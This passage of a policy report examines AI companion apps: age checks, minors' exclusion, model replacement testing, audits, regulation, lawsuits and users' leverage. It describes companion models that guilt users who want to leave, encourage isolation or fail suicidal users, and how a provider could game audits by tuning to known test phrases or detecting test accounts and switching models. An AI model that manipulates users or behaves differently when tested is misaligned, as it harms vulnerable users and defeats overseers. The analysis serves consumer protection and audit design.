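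Age estimates will misclassify many adults as minors. Suppose 100,000 of Lantern's million users are minors, and its system identifies 90% of them but mistakes 5% of adults for minors. It correctly restricts 90,000 minors, misses 10,000 and wrongly restricts 45,000 adults, so one in three of the people it restricts is an adult. These figures are invented, but any provider whose users are mostly adults will face the same problem.

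An adult mistaken for a minor can correct the error by proving his age, but he gives up some privacy to do so. ITIF objects that universal age checks make companies collect more personal information. Companion providers already hold users' confessions, so a leak linking them to legal names would be much worse than a leak of either alone. One poster in the Reddit study stopped using a platform after it asked to verify their face.

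New York requires providers to immediately delete information collected for an age check, with exceptions for legal compliance, and Georgia normally allows them 24 hours. These rules help, although users can't see whether a provider has obeyed them. ITIF would instead have parents mark a device as a child's, and the device would then signal every app. Adult users wouldn't have to do anything, but the system wouldn't protect a child whose parents never set it up or who borrows another phone.

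Adults in New York who refuse an age check will get the child's version, without the memory or the affection. That would be a serious disruption for someone who has had a companion for two years. Lantern should tell its New York users well before January, offer the anonymous method first and keep each companion's memories intact while the user decides. The state could reasonably reply that a one-off check is a small burden if it keeps children out, but that depends largely on whether the check works and is really anonymous.

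### When Character.AI shut teenagers out

Character.AI first moved minors to a more conservative model. On 29 October 2025, before any state required it, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower that limit. Teenagers could still use other features, such as making videos and stories with characters.

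Excluding children is the surest way to stop a character from manipulating them, as long as the provider can tell who is a child. It also avoids the question of how much affection is too much. The case for exclusion was strong on one app in the Reddit study. In some accounts, users said they were underage and the character continued with sexual language anyway.

About 9% of American teenagers had used Character.AI in 2025, so its exclusion of minors affected many people. The available evidence doesn't show whether the excluded teenagers turned to friends, moved to another chatbot or lied about their age. In each case, Character.AI's own figures would show a fall in the number of minors chatting.

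Namvarpour and colleagues found that some writers had lost something they valued because of age restrictions. One said an app had helped them manage their mental health, but that they could no longer use it because they were a minor. Others accepted limits on sexual content but objected to losing comfort and creative play as well. Isolated teenagers probably have the most to lose, since they may have no friends to turn to instead.

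That is a good argument against cutting people off abruptly, but it doesn't show that teenagers should keep a companion indefinitely. The same teenager is also the least able to get help if the companion encourages him to harm himself, and companion apps have handled such emergencies badly. Four weeks was more notice than Soulmate's users had, but gradually lowering the time limit doesn't give a lonely teenager anyone else to talk to. A few weeks' warning, a copy of the chats and an introduction to a youth service staffed by people would answer much of the objection.

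Excluding a teenager from an app also doesn't delete what he has already told it. Brinsa reports in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that after Character.AI went bankrupt, a bidder offered $10 million for a package that included the app and users' chat histories. The deal depends on transferring the records without asking users again. A provider that excludes minors should let them download their chats and then delete its own copy, unless the law requires it to keep one.

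### What protects a dependent adult?

These laws do very little to protect the woman who buys embers she can't afford. For adults, Washington requires operators to give notices that the companion isn't human, prevent it from claiming otherwise and have a crisis protocol. It bans eight manipulative techniques only when the user is a minor, so a companion may still tell her that it will be lonely without her.

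General consumer law may cover some of this. The Associated Press story on ABC News also reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and a companion AI that pleads with a user to stay may not be deceiving anyone.

Most of Washington's list could apply to adults without taking away anything they would miss.

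| What Washington restricts for minors | A reasonable rule for adults |
|---|---|
| Prompts to return for emotional support | Off unless the user turns them on |
| Excessive praise that deepens attachment | Allowed, but the provider may not train for attachment |
| Romance | Allowed |
| Distress or guilt when the user wants to leave | Banned |
| Encouraging isolation or sole reliance | Banned |
| Encouraging secrecy from trusted adults | No discouraging the user from confiding in a friend, partner or doctor |
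| Discouraging breaks | Banned |
| Purchases presented as necessary to keep the relationship | Banned |

An adult might object that she likes a possessive character and asked for one. Lantern can let Wren play a jealous lover in a story, as long as Wren drops the part when she really wants to log off or cancel. It will sometimes be unclear whether she does, but the worst result of a mistake is a goodbye that is less dramatic than she wanted. These rules would also protect minors whom an age check misses.

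Some users need extra protection even when a companion never manipulates them, because they can still become dependent on it. Hours of use and sadness at the thought of losing the companion are poor signs of dependence. Better signs are that a user has tried to cut down and failed, or is losing sleep, work, money or friends. The company that runs the companion could ask users about these signs every few months, let them decline to answer, and keep the answers away from the staff who set retention targets. If it secretly scored their chats for dependence instead, it would be collecting another intimate fact about them without their consent.

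A general duty to prevent dependence can also harm people who are already dependent, because abruptly removing a companion is one of the worst remedies for them. China's rules against encouraging dependence led platforms to remove personas that adults such as the restaurant owner relied on.

Lantern could let her control the pace. She might set a spending cap that takes a week to raise, ask Wren to end their conversations at eleven, or lock the app for a month, as some gamblers do with betting sites. If she wants to leave altogether, she could shorten the conversations over several weeks while Wren helps her plan an evening with a friend she has been turning down.

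## How would a developer apply the standards, and how could outsiders check?

Suppose Marlow, a company with 14 staff, runs a companion app with 200,000 users. The app's character, Otis, uses a rented model. On 1 March, the supplier announces that it will retire the model on 30 April. Marlow has 60 days to choose a replacement, test it and prepare its users, and it would also like to cut its costs.

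### Sixty days to replace a model

| Date | Inside Marlow | What users learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | An engineer lists every part that will change, and a reviewer classifies the change | Nothing yet |
| 3 March | Staff fix the release limits and start testing | The old model ends on 30 April; chats and memories will stay |
| 24 March | The reviewer approves or blocks the release | Nothing new |
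| 31 March | Both versions start running side by side | How Otis will differ, why, and how to switch versions |
| 30 April | The supplier shuts down the old model | A reminder one week earlier |
| Until 30 June | Staff follow complaints and repeat the tests | What Marlow has fixed since the change |

The person who wants a change shouldn't decide how serious it is. Marlow distinguishes routine changes that users are unlikely to notice, noticeable changes that require 30 days' notice, and urgent changes that remove a specific danger. A new model counts as noticeable unless tests show otherwise. The engineer's form also covers the four risk factors from the study of 30 disruptions, so Marlow has to plan its explanation and practical help before it picks a model.

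Marlow has 14 employees whose jobs all depend on subscriptions, so it hires an outside reviewer, whom it could share with other small apps. She gets a fixed fee under a two-year contract and sees the test results but not the revenue forecasts. If she blocks a release, the chief executive can overrule her only in writing, and Marlow has to tell its users if that happens. She still isn't fully independent, because Marlow could hire someone more lenient when the contract ends.

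Marlow sets its limits before anyone sees the results, because a company with a deadline will be tempted to relax them. It then tests two models, the cheaper of which would cut its computing bill by 40%. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented).

| Test | Limit for release | Cheaper model | Dearer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers no help after an explicit suicidal statement (3,000 conversations) | 0 | 11 | 0 |
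| Discourages the user from leaving or cancelling (1,000 goodbyes) | 10 | 64 | 7 |
| Answers falsely about how Marlow earns money (200 questions) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in warmth on a 10-point scale (ordinary variation is 0.3) | None, but users must hear about it | −0.2 | −0.9 |

The cheaper model sounds almost identical to the old Otis, and most users would probably prefer it. The reviewer blocks it anyway, because it fails people in danger and pleads with people who want to leave. Marlow then tries to make the more expensive model warmer by adding an instruction to be affectionate. This restores the warmth, but Otis now pleads in 41 of 1,000 goodbyes. Marlow removes the instruction and accepts a cooler Otis, putting safety ahead of stability despite the real loss to people who liked him as he was.

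The crisis test needs thousands of conversations because a smaller test can miss a serious fault. A model that fails once in every 100 conversations still has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 in a test (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). As a rule of thumb, *n* conversations without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 3/*n*. At the rate OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, about 300 of Marlow's users would show explicit signs of suicidal planning each week. If Otis completed a test of 300 conversations without a failure, it could still fail about three of these users every week. Completing 3,000 without a failure would lower that limit to about one user every three weeks, provided that real conversations resemble the tests.

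A trial with 2,000 volunteers would work well for finding out whether people dislike the new Otis, but it would reveal very little about emergencies, because only about three volunteers would face one in a given week.

On 31 March, Marlow emails everyone:

> Our supplier is retiring the model behind Otis on 30 April. In our tests, the new version handled emergencies better, but Otis sounded noticeably less warm. We rejected a cheaper model because it tried to stop people leaving. You can switch between the old and new Otis until 30 April, and he will keep your memories in both. You can download your chats at any time, and cancel by 30 May for a refund of your unused subscription.

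Letting people return to the old version creates another conflict, because the old Otis handles crises worse than the new one. Marlow therefore has the new model answer any message that states suicidal intent, and labels the reply.

After the release, Marlow watches for problems mainly through complaints, a short voluntary survey and its own test accounts, some with months of history, because reading users' chats would be a poor way to treat people who confide in Otis. It also tracks how many people switch back. If the crisis test starts failing in May, Marlow can't restore the old model, because the supplier no longer runs it. It needs another tested model in reserve, or a plain version of the app that drops the character and directs people to help.

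Marlow can promise anything that depends on its own files and staff, including an honest account of its income, notice when it changes something, labelled replies and an export. It can't promise that Otis will stay the same for a year or that the supplier will never alter the model without telling anyone. It also can't promise that a person will quickly review every alert, since a detector that wrongly flags even 1% of users would keep nine or ten of its 14 staff reading alerts.

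### What outsiders can see

Anyone can read a companion app's terms. Rauh and colleagues found that the terms of four of the five apps they studied (all except Replika) let the company change them immediately and without notice.

Scripted walk-throughs are also cheap, and an auditor could repeat the Dublin script after every major update to see what changed. But a short session shows only what a new user encounters. Namvarpour and colleagues make a similar criticism of safety studies that send chatbots separate high-risk prompts. A companion can be unsafe because of how it conducts a relationship over months, even if no single sentence would fail a test.

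Testers would catch more of this by using accounts for weeks. Twenty accounts, each active for 15 minutes a day over six weeks, take 210 hours of work, which a university or consumer group could manage. Testers could detect an unannounced change of model, worsening memory or pleas that begin only once the user seems attached. They couldn't tell why any of it happens, because they can't see, for example, the training target that may have produced a plea.

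To check whether a provider meets the standards, an auditor needs access to its records, such as old system prompts, router decisions, test results and the measures used to choose between models. Most of these contain no private conversations. If the auditor needs chats, the provider could run the auditor's searches on its own computers and release only totals, though the auditor would have to check that the provider ran them properly.

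Incident reports cover the rare failures that neither tests nor samples are likely to catch. Rauh and colleagues recommend that providers assess a companion's safety before putting it on the market and report incidents afterwards. In a useful report, the provider would state which version failed, how it found out and whether its tests had missed the fault. Providers will be reluctant to write this down if every report becomes evidence against them, so a regulator might publish the patterns and keep individual reports confidential for a time.

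### Benchmarks, technical standards and certificates

INTIMA, a benchmark that researchers at Hugging Face published in 2025, measures companion behaviour directly. It sends a model 368 prompts covering 31 kinds of behaviour and sorts the replies by whether they reinforce companionship, maintain boundaries or do neither. All the models in the original test reinforced companionship more often than they maintained boundaries.

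That result is hard to use as a pass mark. Otis is designed to reinforce companionship, so a high score shows that he works as intended. A standard for companions would have to separate affection from behaviour that harms the user, such as discouraging her from seeing friends. INTIMA also tests a model on single prompts, but users talk to the model with Marlow's instructions, memory store and filters in place. The crisis benchmarks are closer to what an auditor needs, because failing to offer help is a fault in any product.

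IEEE's recommended practice deals with emulated empathy, which JCOTS defines as language that a model generates to evoke an emotional response without human understanding behind it. In IEEE's terminology, a recommended practice describes what developers should do, while a full standard sets requirements they must meet to conform. An auditor could therefore use the practice as a list of questions but would have difficulty failing a company on it. Colorado's draft rules adopt two technical standards by reference, one on age assurance and one on accessible web content, but neither measures what a companion says to its user.

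A certificate could combine several of these checks, but it should name the version it covers and lapse when the provider replaces the model. Otherwise Marlow could get the old Otis certified in February and still display the badge for a new model in May. The certifier also needs protection from commercial pressure, since a company that finds it too strict can hire a more lenient one.

Little of this happens now. JCOTS concluded in August 2026 that commercial chatbots lack independent, verifiable safety testing, risk assessment and incident reporting. It recommended that legislators require transparency.

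### What regulators have done

Colorado has the most detailed plan for checking providers. Its chatbot law took effect on 12 August 2026, but companies' main duties start on 1 January 2027 and annual reporting on 1 July, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Submits Comments to Inform Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Rulemaking*.

Rules that the Colorado Attorney General proposed in August would make those reports much more informative than a count of crisis referrals. A provider would have to add the total number of conversations and the share of referrals that responded to real signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It would also have to describe how it finds cases that its detector missed and how it checks that its safeguards still work after the service changes. The attorney general could demand the underlying records, or a demonstration, within 30 days.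 Marlow would have to report the same things as a company with ten million users, though it could reuse a similar report written for another state.

The August draft has at least one plain mistake. It asks for the first report by 1 July 2027, but the report is supposed to cover all of 2027.

The attorney general issued a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that companies would see the final rules only shortly before they applied. The attorney general's office had offered to focus first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw replied that this was not binding, and asked for at least twelve months to comply after publication. The complaint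 seems fair for a company like Marlow, which has no compliance department, but the delay would leave users with only promises for another year.

*Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado* (Wilson, 2026) reports parents' complaint that phrases such as "reasonable measures" give companies too much discretion. EPIC, a privacy group, and two other organisations asked for stronger rules, and EPIC's lawyer testified at the hearing. The August draft partly addresses the parents' complaint by listing what the state would look for, including realistic tests of whether a companion uses guilt or loneliness to keep a minor talking.

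Similarly, a new California law requires documented risk assessments and a published child safety policy for AI companions available to children, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado*.

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry and, as Axios' *AI+ Government* reported, demanded information from seven companies about chatbots' negative effects on children and teenagers. The commission also asked how the companies earn money from engagement and how they develop and approve characters. Such an inquiry is not an accusation of lawbreaking, but the commission can use it to compel companies to disclose information that outsiders could not get from test accounts.

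States have also gone to court. In January 2026, Kentucky's attorney general became the first to sue Character.AI on behalf of a state, alleging that the app exposed children to sexual conduct, exploitation and substance abuse (Bloomberg Government, *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*).

Italy's €5 million fine against Replika's maker was large for this market, at roughly a twentieth of what analysts expected all dedicated companion apps to earn in 2025. But it came more than two years after the Italian authority first ordered the company to stop processing users' data, and it did little to change the rest of the industry. Six months after the fine, Rauh and colleagues tested other companion apps and found privacy failings they considered similar in principle.

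### Who writes the definitions

A provider can avoid all these checks if the law doesn't cover its product. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared chatbot bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. All six closely resembled a law that Oregon had just passed, but were less strict with companies. Every bill except Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service, which could have excluded popular products from Meta and Google. The bills also restricted lawsuits and required companies to treat users as minors in fewer circumstances.

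Google had supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and its representative suggested changes to Hawaii's text at a hearing. The company didn't respond when Transformer asked about its role. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he hadn't seen a model bill. He described Google as "consistent on what they want to see" when it works with lawmakers on individual provisions. His group also argued that Hawaii's wording could push companies into intrusive age checks.

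The shared wording suggests coordination but doesn't show who drafted it. Four of the six bills, those in Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii and Idaho, became laws that Tobey and colleagues compared, though legislators amended some of them before passage.

Supplying text to legislators isn't improper in itself, and the industry's critics do it too. More than 70 organisations have endorsed Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill*. Its supporters publish it under their own names, so a legislator or journalist can see whose interests a clause serves. A company that proposes an exemption for its own products should also publish the proposal under its own name.

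Disputes over which chatbots a law covers can continue after it passes. In Colorado, some exemptions depend on whether a company designed its service "to simulate emotional companionship". Under the August draft, the state would consider whether users can give the chatbot a name or backstory, whether it remembers past conversations, and whether its developer failed to address flattery. A general chatbot could meet several of these tests. NetChoice, a technology trade group, told the state that overbroad definitions were the greatest risk of unintended consequences under either of the state's new AI laws, and asked for exceptions.

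### Passing the checks without treating users better

Colorado's figure for referral accuracy is a sensible measure, but it can easily reward the wrong behavior. Suppose 300 of Marlow's users are in danger in a given week, and each user is referred at most once.

| Detector | People in danger it refers | People it misses | False alarms | Referral accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 285 | 15 | 1,997 | 12.5% |
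| Strict | 150 | 150 | 20 | 88% |

The strict detector scores far better on this measure but misses ten times as many people, possibly because it ignores everything except explicit statements. Under the draft, providers should explain how they find missed cases, but they can choose the measure. Requiring an estimate of missed cases from an outside sample would give them much less reason to use a strict detector to improve their score.

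Public tests have a related weakness. If Marlow knows the farewell phrases that auditors use, it can train Otis to answer those phrases politely and leave his other habits alone. It could also move the pressure elsewhere, so that Otis says goodnight politely but sends a hurt-sounding notification the next morning. A dishonest provider could even recognise a test account by its new phone and scripted messages, and switch it to a safer model. For years, Volkswagen sold cars that similarly detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them.

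Good documentation can also hide poor treatment of users. Colorado's draft gives weight to documents showing that a company evaluated its safeguards, which a large provider can produce more easily than it can give up revenue. Marlow's reviewer could sign a complete file for a companion that makes people miserable.

Auditors can make cheating harder by changing their scripts, keeping some tests secret and using old accounts borrowed from consenting users. They can also survey users. If an auditor asked 500 people who had recently cancelled whether Otis had let them do so the first time they tried, Marlow couldn't change their answers by preparing Otis for a test.

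## What can users demand, and what leverage do they have?

The most common demand in the campaign to save GPT-4o was that OpenAI answer for its decisions, which was slightly more common than the demand to bring the model back. Wu's August 2026 analysis covers 61,846 posts on X that used #Keep4o between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the posts clear enough to interpret, 48% made a specific demand, and many of those made more than one.

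| What the post demanded | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|
| That the company explain major changes, respond to users and take responsibility | 46% |
| Continued access to GPT-4o | 42% |
| An end to changes in how the model behaves, including rerouting | 21% |
| Control over which model they use | 20% |
| An end to portraying users as addicted, deluded or fake | 13% |
| Respect for the rights and welfare of users or AI | 12% |
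| Fair notice, time to move and an adequate replacement | 12% |
| Long-term preservation, or a way to run the model independently | 4% |
| Compensation or another specific remedy | 1% |

About three times as many posts made only other demands (15,947) as asked only for access to GPT-4o (5,132).

These figures describe committed campaigners. Just 6,270 accounts wrote the posts, about ten each on average, and people who were glad to see GPT-4o go had little reason to use the hashtag. A smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts. Wu has checked how consistently models and one human researcher classify users' reasons, using 200 posts, but has not yet run the same checks on users' demands. Sorting errors could therefore explain the gap between 46% and 42%, but almost certainly not the gap between either figure and 1%.

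Hardly anyone in the campaign asked for money, which is what contracts and courts are best at providing.

### What the contract is worth

The terms of service usually favour the provider. Rauh and colleagues found that all five companion apps they audited had terms implying that users are solely responsible for how the service works, including their own safety and what the model generates. The providers of four of the apps can change the terms without notice, so they could remove a promise before a user needs it.

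Several apps' terms also specify which law applies or where arbitration (a private hearing in place of a court case) must happen: California for Replika and Paradot, Maryland for Nomi and Singapore for Linky. A user in Dublin, for example, is unlikely to pursue a refund of one month's subscription in Singapore.

EU law may not allow such terms. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a term that the consumer couldn't negotiate is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense. An unfair term doesn't bind the consumer, though the rest of the contract normally stands. Terms that may be unfair under the directive include those that exclude liability for death or injury caused by the company, or let it alter the contract without a valid reason stated in advance. Rauh and colleagues consider the clauses on jurisdiction and arbitration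 incompatible with EU consumer rights when people get the app through an app store in the EU, but a court would still have to judge each term.

A user is unlikely to sue over €10, even with a good case, but collective redress makes small claims worth pursuing. Under Directive (EU) 2020/1828, a consumer organisation approved by a member state can ask a court to stop an unlawful practice and can claim refunds or compensation on users' behalf. If Lantern unlawfully changed Wren and owed each of 20,000 users €10, one organisation could claim €200,000. Users don't have to join a case that seeks only to stop the practice, but countries differ on whether they must sign up to receive compensation.

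An order to stop changing companions without notice would come closer to what the #Keep4o users wanted than compensation would. But collective redress only helps if the provider has broken a law that it covers. The report by the Sciences Po clinic and BEUC recommends strengthening collective redress, easing the burden of proof for people harmed by AI, and letting them claim compensation for psychological damage.

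### What the lawsuits have achieved

The suits against Character.AI show the leverage litigation can provide and its limits. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of Megan Garcia's case over the death of her 14-year-old son. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with her and several other families. A settlement can compensate a family without a trial, but it leaves other users with no ruling on whether the company was liable.

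On 12 October 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets an American company keep running while it reorganises or sells itself. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) quotes the company's chief executive blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company blamed high development costs and had more than $50 million in debt. The lawsuits against Character.AI probably contributed to its bankruptcy, but it's unclear how much.

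A Chapter 11 filing automatically pauses most private lawsuits against the company, and the people suing it have to seek payment alongside its other creditors. According to Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, so a buyer doesn't take on the lawsuits. Disney has offered $20 million for a non-exclusive, permanent licence to its intellectual property. If that were all the money available and every creditor ranked equally, each would get less than 40 cents on the dollar, before the costs of the bankruptcy.

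*Disney Wants Character.AI's Tech Without Its Lawsuits* (Park, 2026) relays a Wired report that Disney asked Character.AI to go bankrupt so that Disney could get the technology without the lawsuits. Character.AI's notice mentions a services agreement the two companies signed on 18 September, more than three weeks before the bankruptcy filing. The date fits Wired's account but doesn't show who suggested bankruptcy.

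Users may also lose their companions. Tech Times UK's *Disney Wanted Its Characters Gone From Character.AI* (2026) reports that Character.AI has warned that its consumer platform will shut down if nobody buys the core business. The court scheduled an auction for 1 December and a hearing on the sale for 3 and 4 December. Written objections to the sale were due by 18 November, 13 days after the company published the notice on its blog.

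OpenAI has far more money to pay damages, and people continue to sue it. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued in August 2025 over his death. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026) reports a mother's allegation that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's death. On 16 October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs, announced three more suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. These are allegations of negligence or dangerous design. Such claims do little for someone whose companion has merely turned cold, because American law makes it hard to recover damages for purely emotional harm.

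Some of the state laws on companion chatbots let individuals sue without proving a large loss.

| State | Who can sue | What a user can claim |
|---|---|---|
| California, in force | People the violation has injured | Actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees and a court order |
| Oregon, from January 2027 | People the violation has harmed | At least $1,000 per violation |
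| Washington, from January 2027 | People with an injury to their "business or property", under the state's Consumer Protection Act | Actual losses, which a court can increase within a cap, plus legal fees |
| Georgia, from July 2027 | Only the attorney general | Nothing directly |

These rights cover only the duties in each statute, such as telling users that the companion is an AI and having a crisis protocol. None of the four laws requires providers to give notice before changing a companion's personality. Washington's wording makes it hard to claim for distress, although a user might recover a subscription fee.

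Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for or guard against harm to children. The public safety evaluations it proposes would give families evidence to use in court besides their own chat logs.

An arbitration clause can also stop Americans from suing as a group, since the Supreme Court has allowed companies to combine such clauses with a ban on class actions. Users can sometimes put pressure on a company by filing thousands of individual claims, because the company often pays most of the fees for each one. Amazon dropped its arbitration clause in 2021 after customers filed about 75,000 claims. Using this tactic against a companion app would take a large, well-organised group of angry users.

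### What protest won in August and lost in February

In August 2025, users got GPT-4o back within days without going to court. Lai argues that taking away users' choice turned individual complaints into a campaign about rights. In Lai's sample, posts about lost choice were more likely to use the language of rights. But Lai searched for set phrases, so the analysis can't show that losing the choice caused the protest.

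Wu found that posting peaked around GPT-4o's final retirement from ChatGPT in February 2026, but the campaign did not change OpenAI's decision.

Several things had changed by then. The first withdrawal was sudden and disrupted people's work, so even users with no attachment to the model had reason to complain. OpenAI later acknowledged that some of them had needed more time to switch models. By February it had newer models to offer, had given some notice, and could point to GPT-4o's low use. Keeping the model had probably also become a greater legal risk, since the Raines sued after OpenAI had brought it back. That may have influenced the decision, though OpenAI didn't give it as a reason.

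The campaign also had little financial leverage over a company of OpenAI's size. If all 6,270 accounts had belonged to $20-a-month subscribers and all had cancelled, OpenAI would have lost about $1.5 million a year, a tiny fraction of what ChatGPT's adverts earn. A small provider is much more exposed to cancellations. Replika, for example, depended on the users it had upset, and it soon restored the old version for existing users.

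Users who protest seem most likely to win changes that are easy for the provider to grant, such as longer notice before a model is retired. OpenAI has given longer notice of later retirements. The campaign may have helped, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

### Do attached users know what is good for them?

Attachment may distort users' judgement, which is one reason to ignore such campaigns. The trials by Kirk and colleagues suggest that people can grow attached to an AI without discernible benefit. Some people also say GPT-4o harmed them. Carroll (2026), in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*, reports on a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking. Someone in a manic episode might sincerely campaign to keep a model that was making the episode worse.

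In November 2025, an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and added, "I hope it dies soon". The post was later deleted, but Wu quotes it.

Many users find this attitude insulting. One post in Lai's study compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who says, "No, you don't know what you want. I know what you want!" In Wu's study, about 13% of the posts that made a demand objected to stigma, such as users being called addicted or having their posts dismissed as spam.

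The worry about judgement is justified for some individuals, but it's a weak reason to dismiss the whole campaign. Neither Wu nor Lai has information about users' mental health, and some people wanted GPT-4o for work. The provider isn't impartial either, since it saves money by retiring an old model and can earn money by keeping people attached to a new one.

Most of the demands also don't depend on users being right about what is good for them. Someone who relies too heavily on a companion may be wrong to want it forever, but she can still reasonably ask why the company changed it and how long she has to prepare. Her attachment matters mainly to whether she should keep the companion, and it doesn't settle that question. While users are well, a provider could ask them what it should do if they later seem unwell, much as ChatGPT lets users choose a trusted contact in advance.

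### Leaving with the companion, or without it

A user can leave without anyone's agreement, but many people attached to a companion see no good alternative. Only 2.3% of the posts Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives. In 28% of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, the user said nothing else was equivalent. A provider that knows this has less reason to fear that unhappy users will cancel.

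Exporting data makes leaving easier. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a user can ask for a copy of her personal data, which the company must normally supply within a month. She can also ask for the data she provided in a format that other software can read, if the company processes it under a contract or with her consent. This second right plainly covers her own messages. It's less clear whether it covers Wren's replies or the notes Lantern's software wrote about her, but she can probably get much of that material by asking for a copy. Rauh and colleagues found that Linky and Nomi didn't give users the information about their data rights that the GDPR requires, but users have those rights even if a company doesn't tell them.

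A user who moves to a rival app gives a second company her most private conversations while the first may still hold them, and the new provider can change its companion just as easily. It makes sense to export everything, check that the file opens, and try the new app for a few weeks before cancelling the old one. She can then ask the first company to delete her data.

Running a companion at home removes the provider altogether. The user downloads a model with published weights, gives it a character description and stores the conversations herself. The main limit is the computer's memory:

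memory for the weights in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Parameters are the numbers that make up the trained model. A model with 12 billion of them, compressed to 4 bits each, needs about 6 gigabytes of memory, which fits on many gaming graphics cards. A model with 70 billion needs about 35 gigabytes and much more expensive hardware. Both need more memory for the conversation, and compression usually makes the replies slightly worse.

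If a user runs a companion on her own computer, nobody else can retire it, reroute its messages or train it to sell things. It can still drift in a long conversation, and she can lose it if her disk breaks. She also can't recreate GPT-4o this way unless OpenAI publishes the weights, as some campaigners asked it to do.

The most serious drawback is that nobody else is responsible for her safety. Some published models have had their safety training removed, and a home set-up has no crisis protocol, trained reviewer or alert to a friend unless she arranges one. She may also have no company to sue if the companion encourages her to harm herself. Self-hosting suits technically skilled people who are well and want privacy and control, but it's a poor choice for someone who relies on a companion to get through suicidal nights.

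### Questions to ask before signing up

Users can leave a companion most easily before they grow fond of it. It helps to save dated copies of the terms and the provider's answers, because either may change later.

| Question for the provider | What to look for, and how to check |
|---|---|
| How do you earn money from me, and what do you measure when you choose between versions of the companion? | A specific measure, such as renewals. Ask the companion the same question and compare the answers. |
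| How many days' notice will you give before a noticeable change? | A number in the contract. Search the terms for "modify" and "without notice", since a clause allowing immediate changes makes the promise nearly worthless. |
| Can I return to the earlier version, for how long and at what price? | A stated period and price. Look at the change log or announcements to see what happened at the last update. |
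| Can I take my chats, memories and character description with me? | A file that other software can read. Request an export in the first week and open it. |
| What will you do if I seem to be in danger, and who will read my messages? | A published protocol. Open the help page and check that its helpline works in your country, without pretending to be in crisis. |
| How do I cancel? | Clear steps that don't involve persuading the companion. Find them before paying. |
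| Who gets my conversations if you sell the company or go bankrupt? | A promise to delete them or ask first. Look in the privacy policy under "sale", "merger" or "bankruptcy". |
| Where can I bring a complaint? | A court or complaints body where you live. Look in the terms under "governing law" and "arbitration". |
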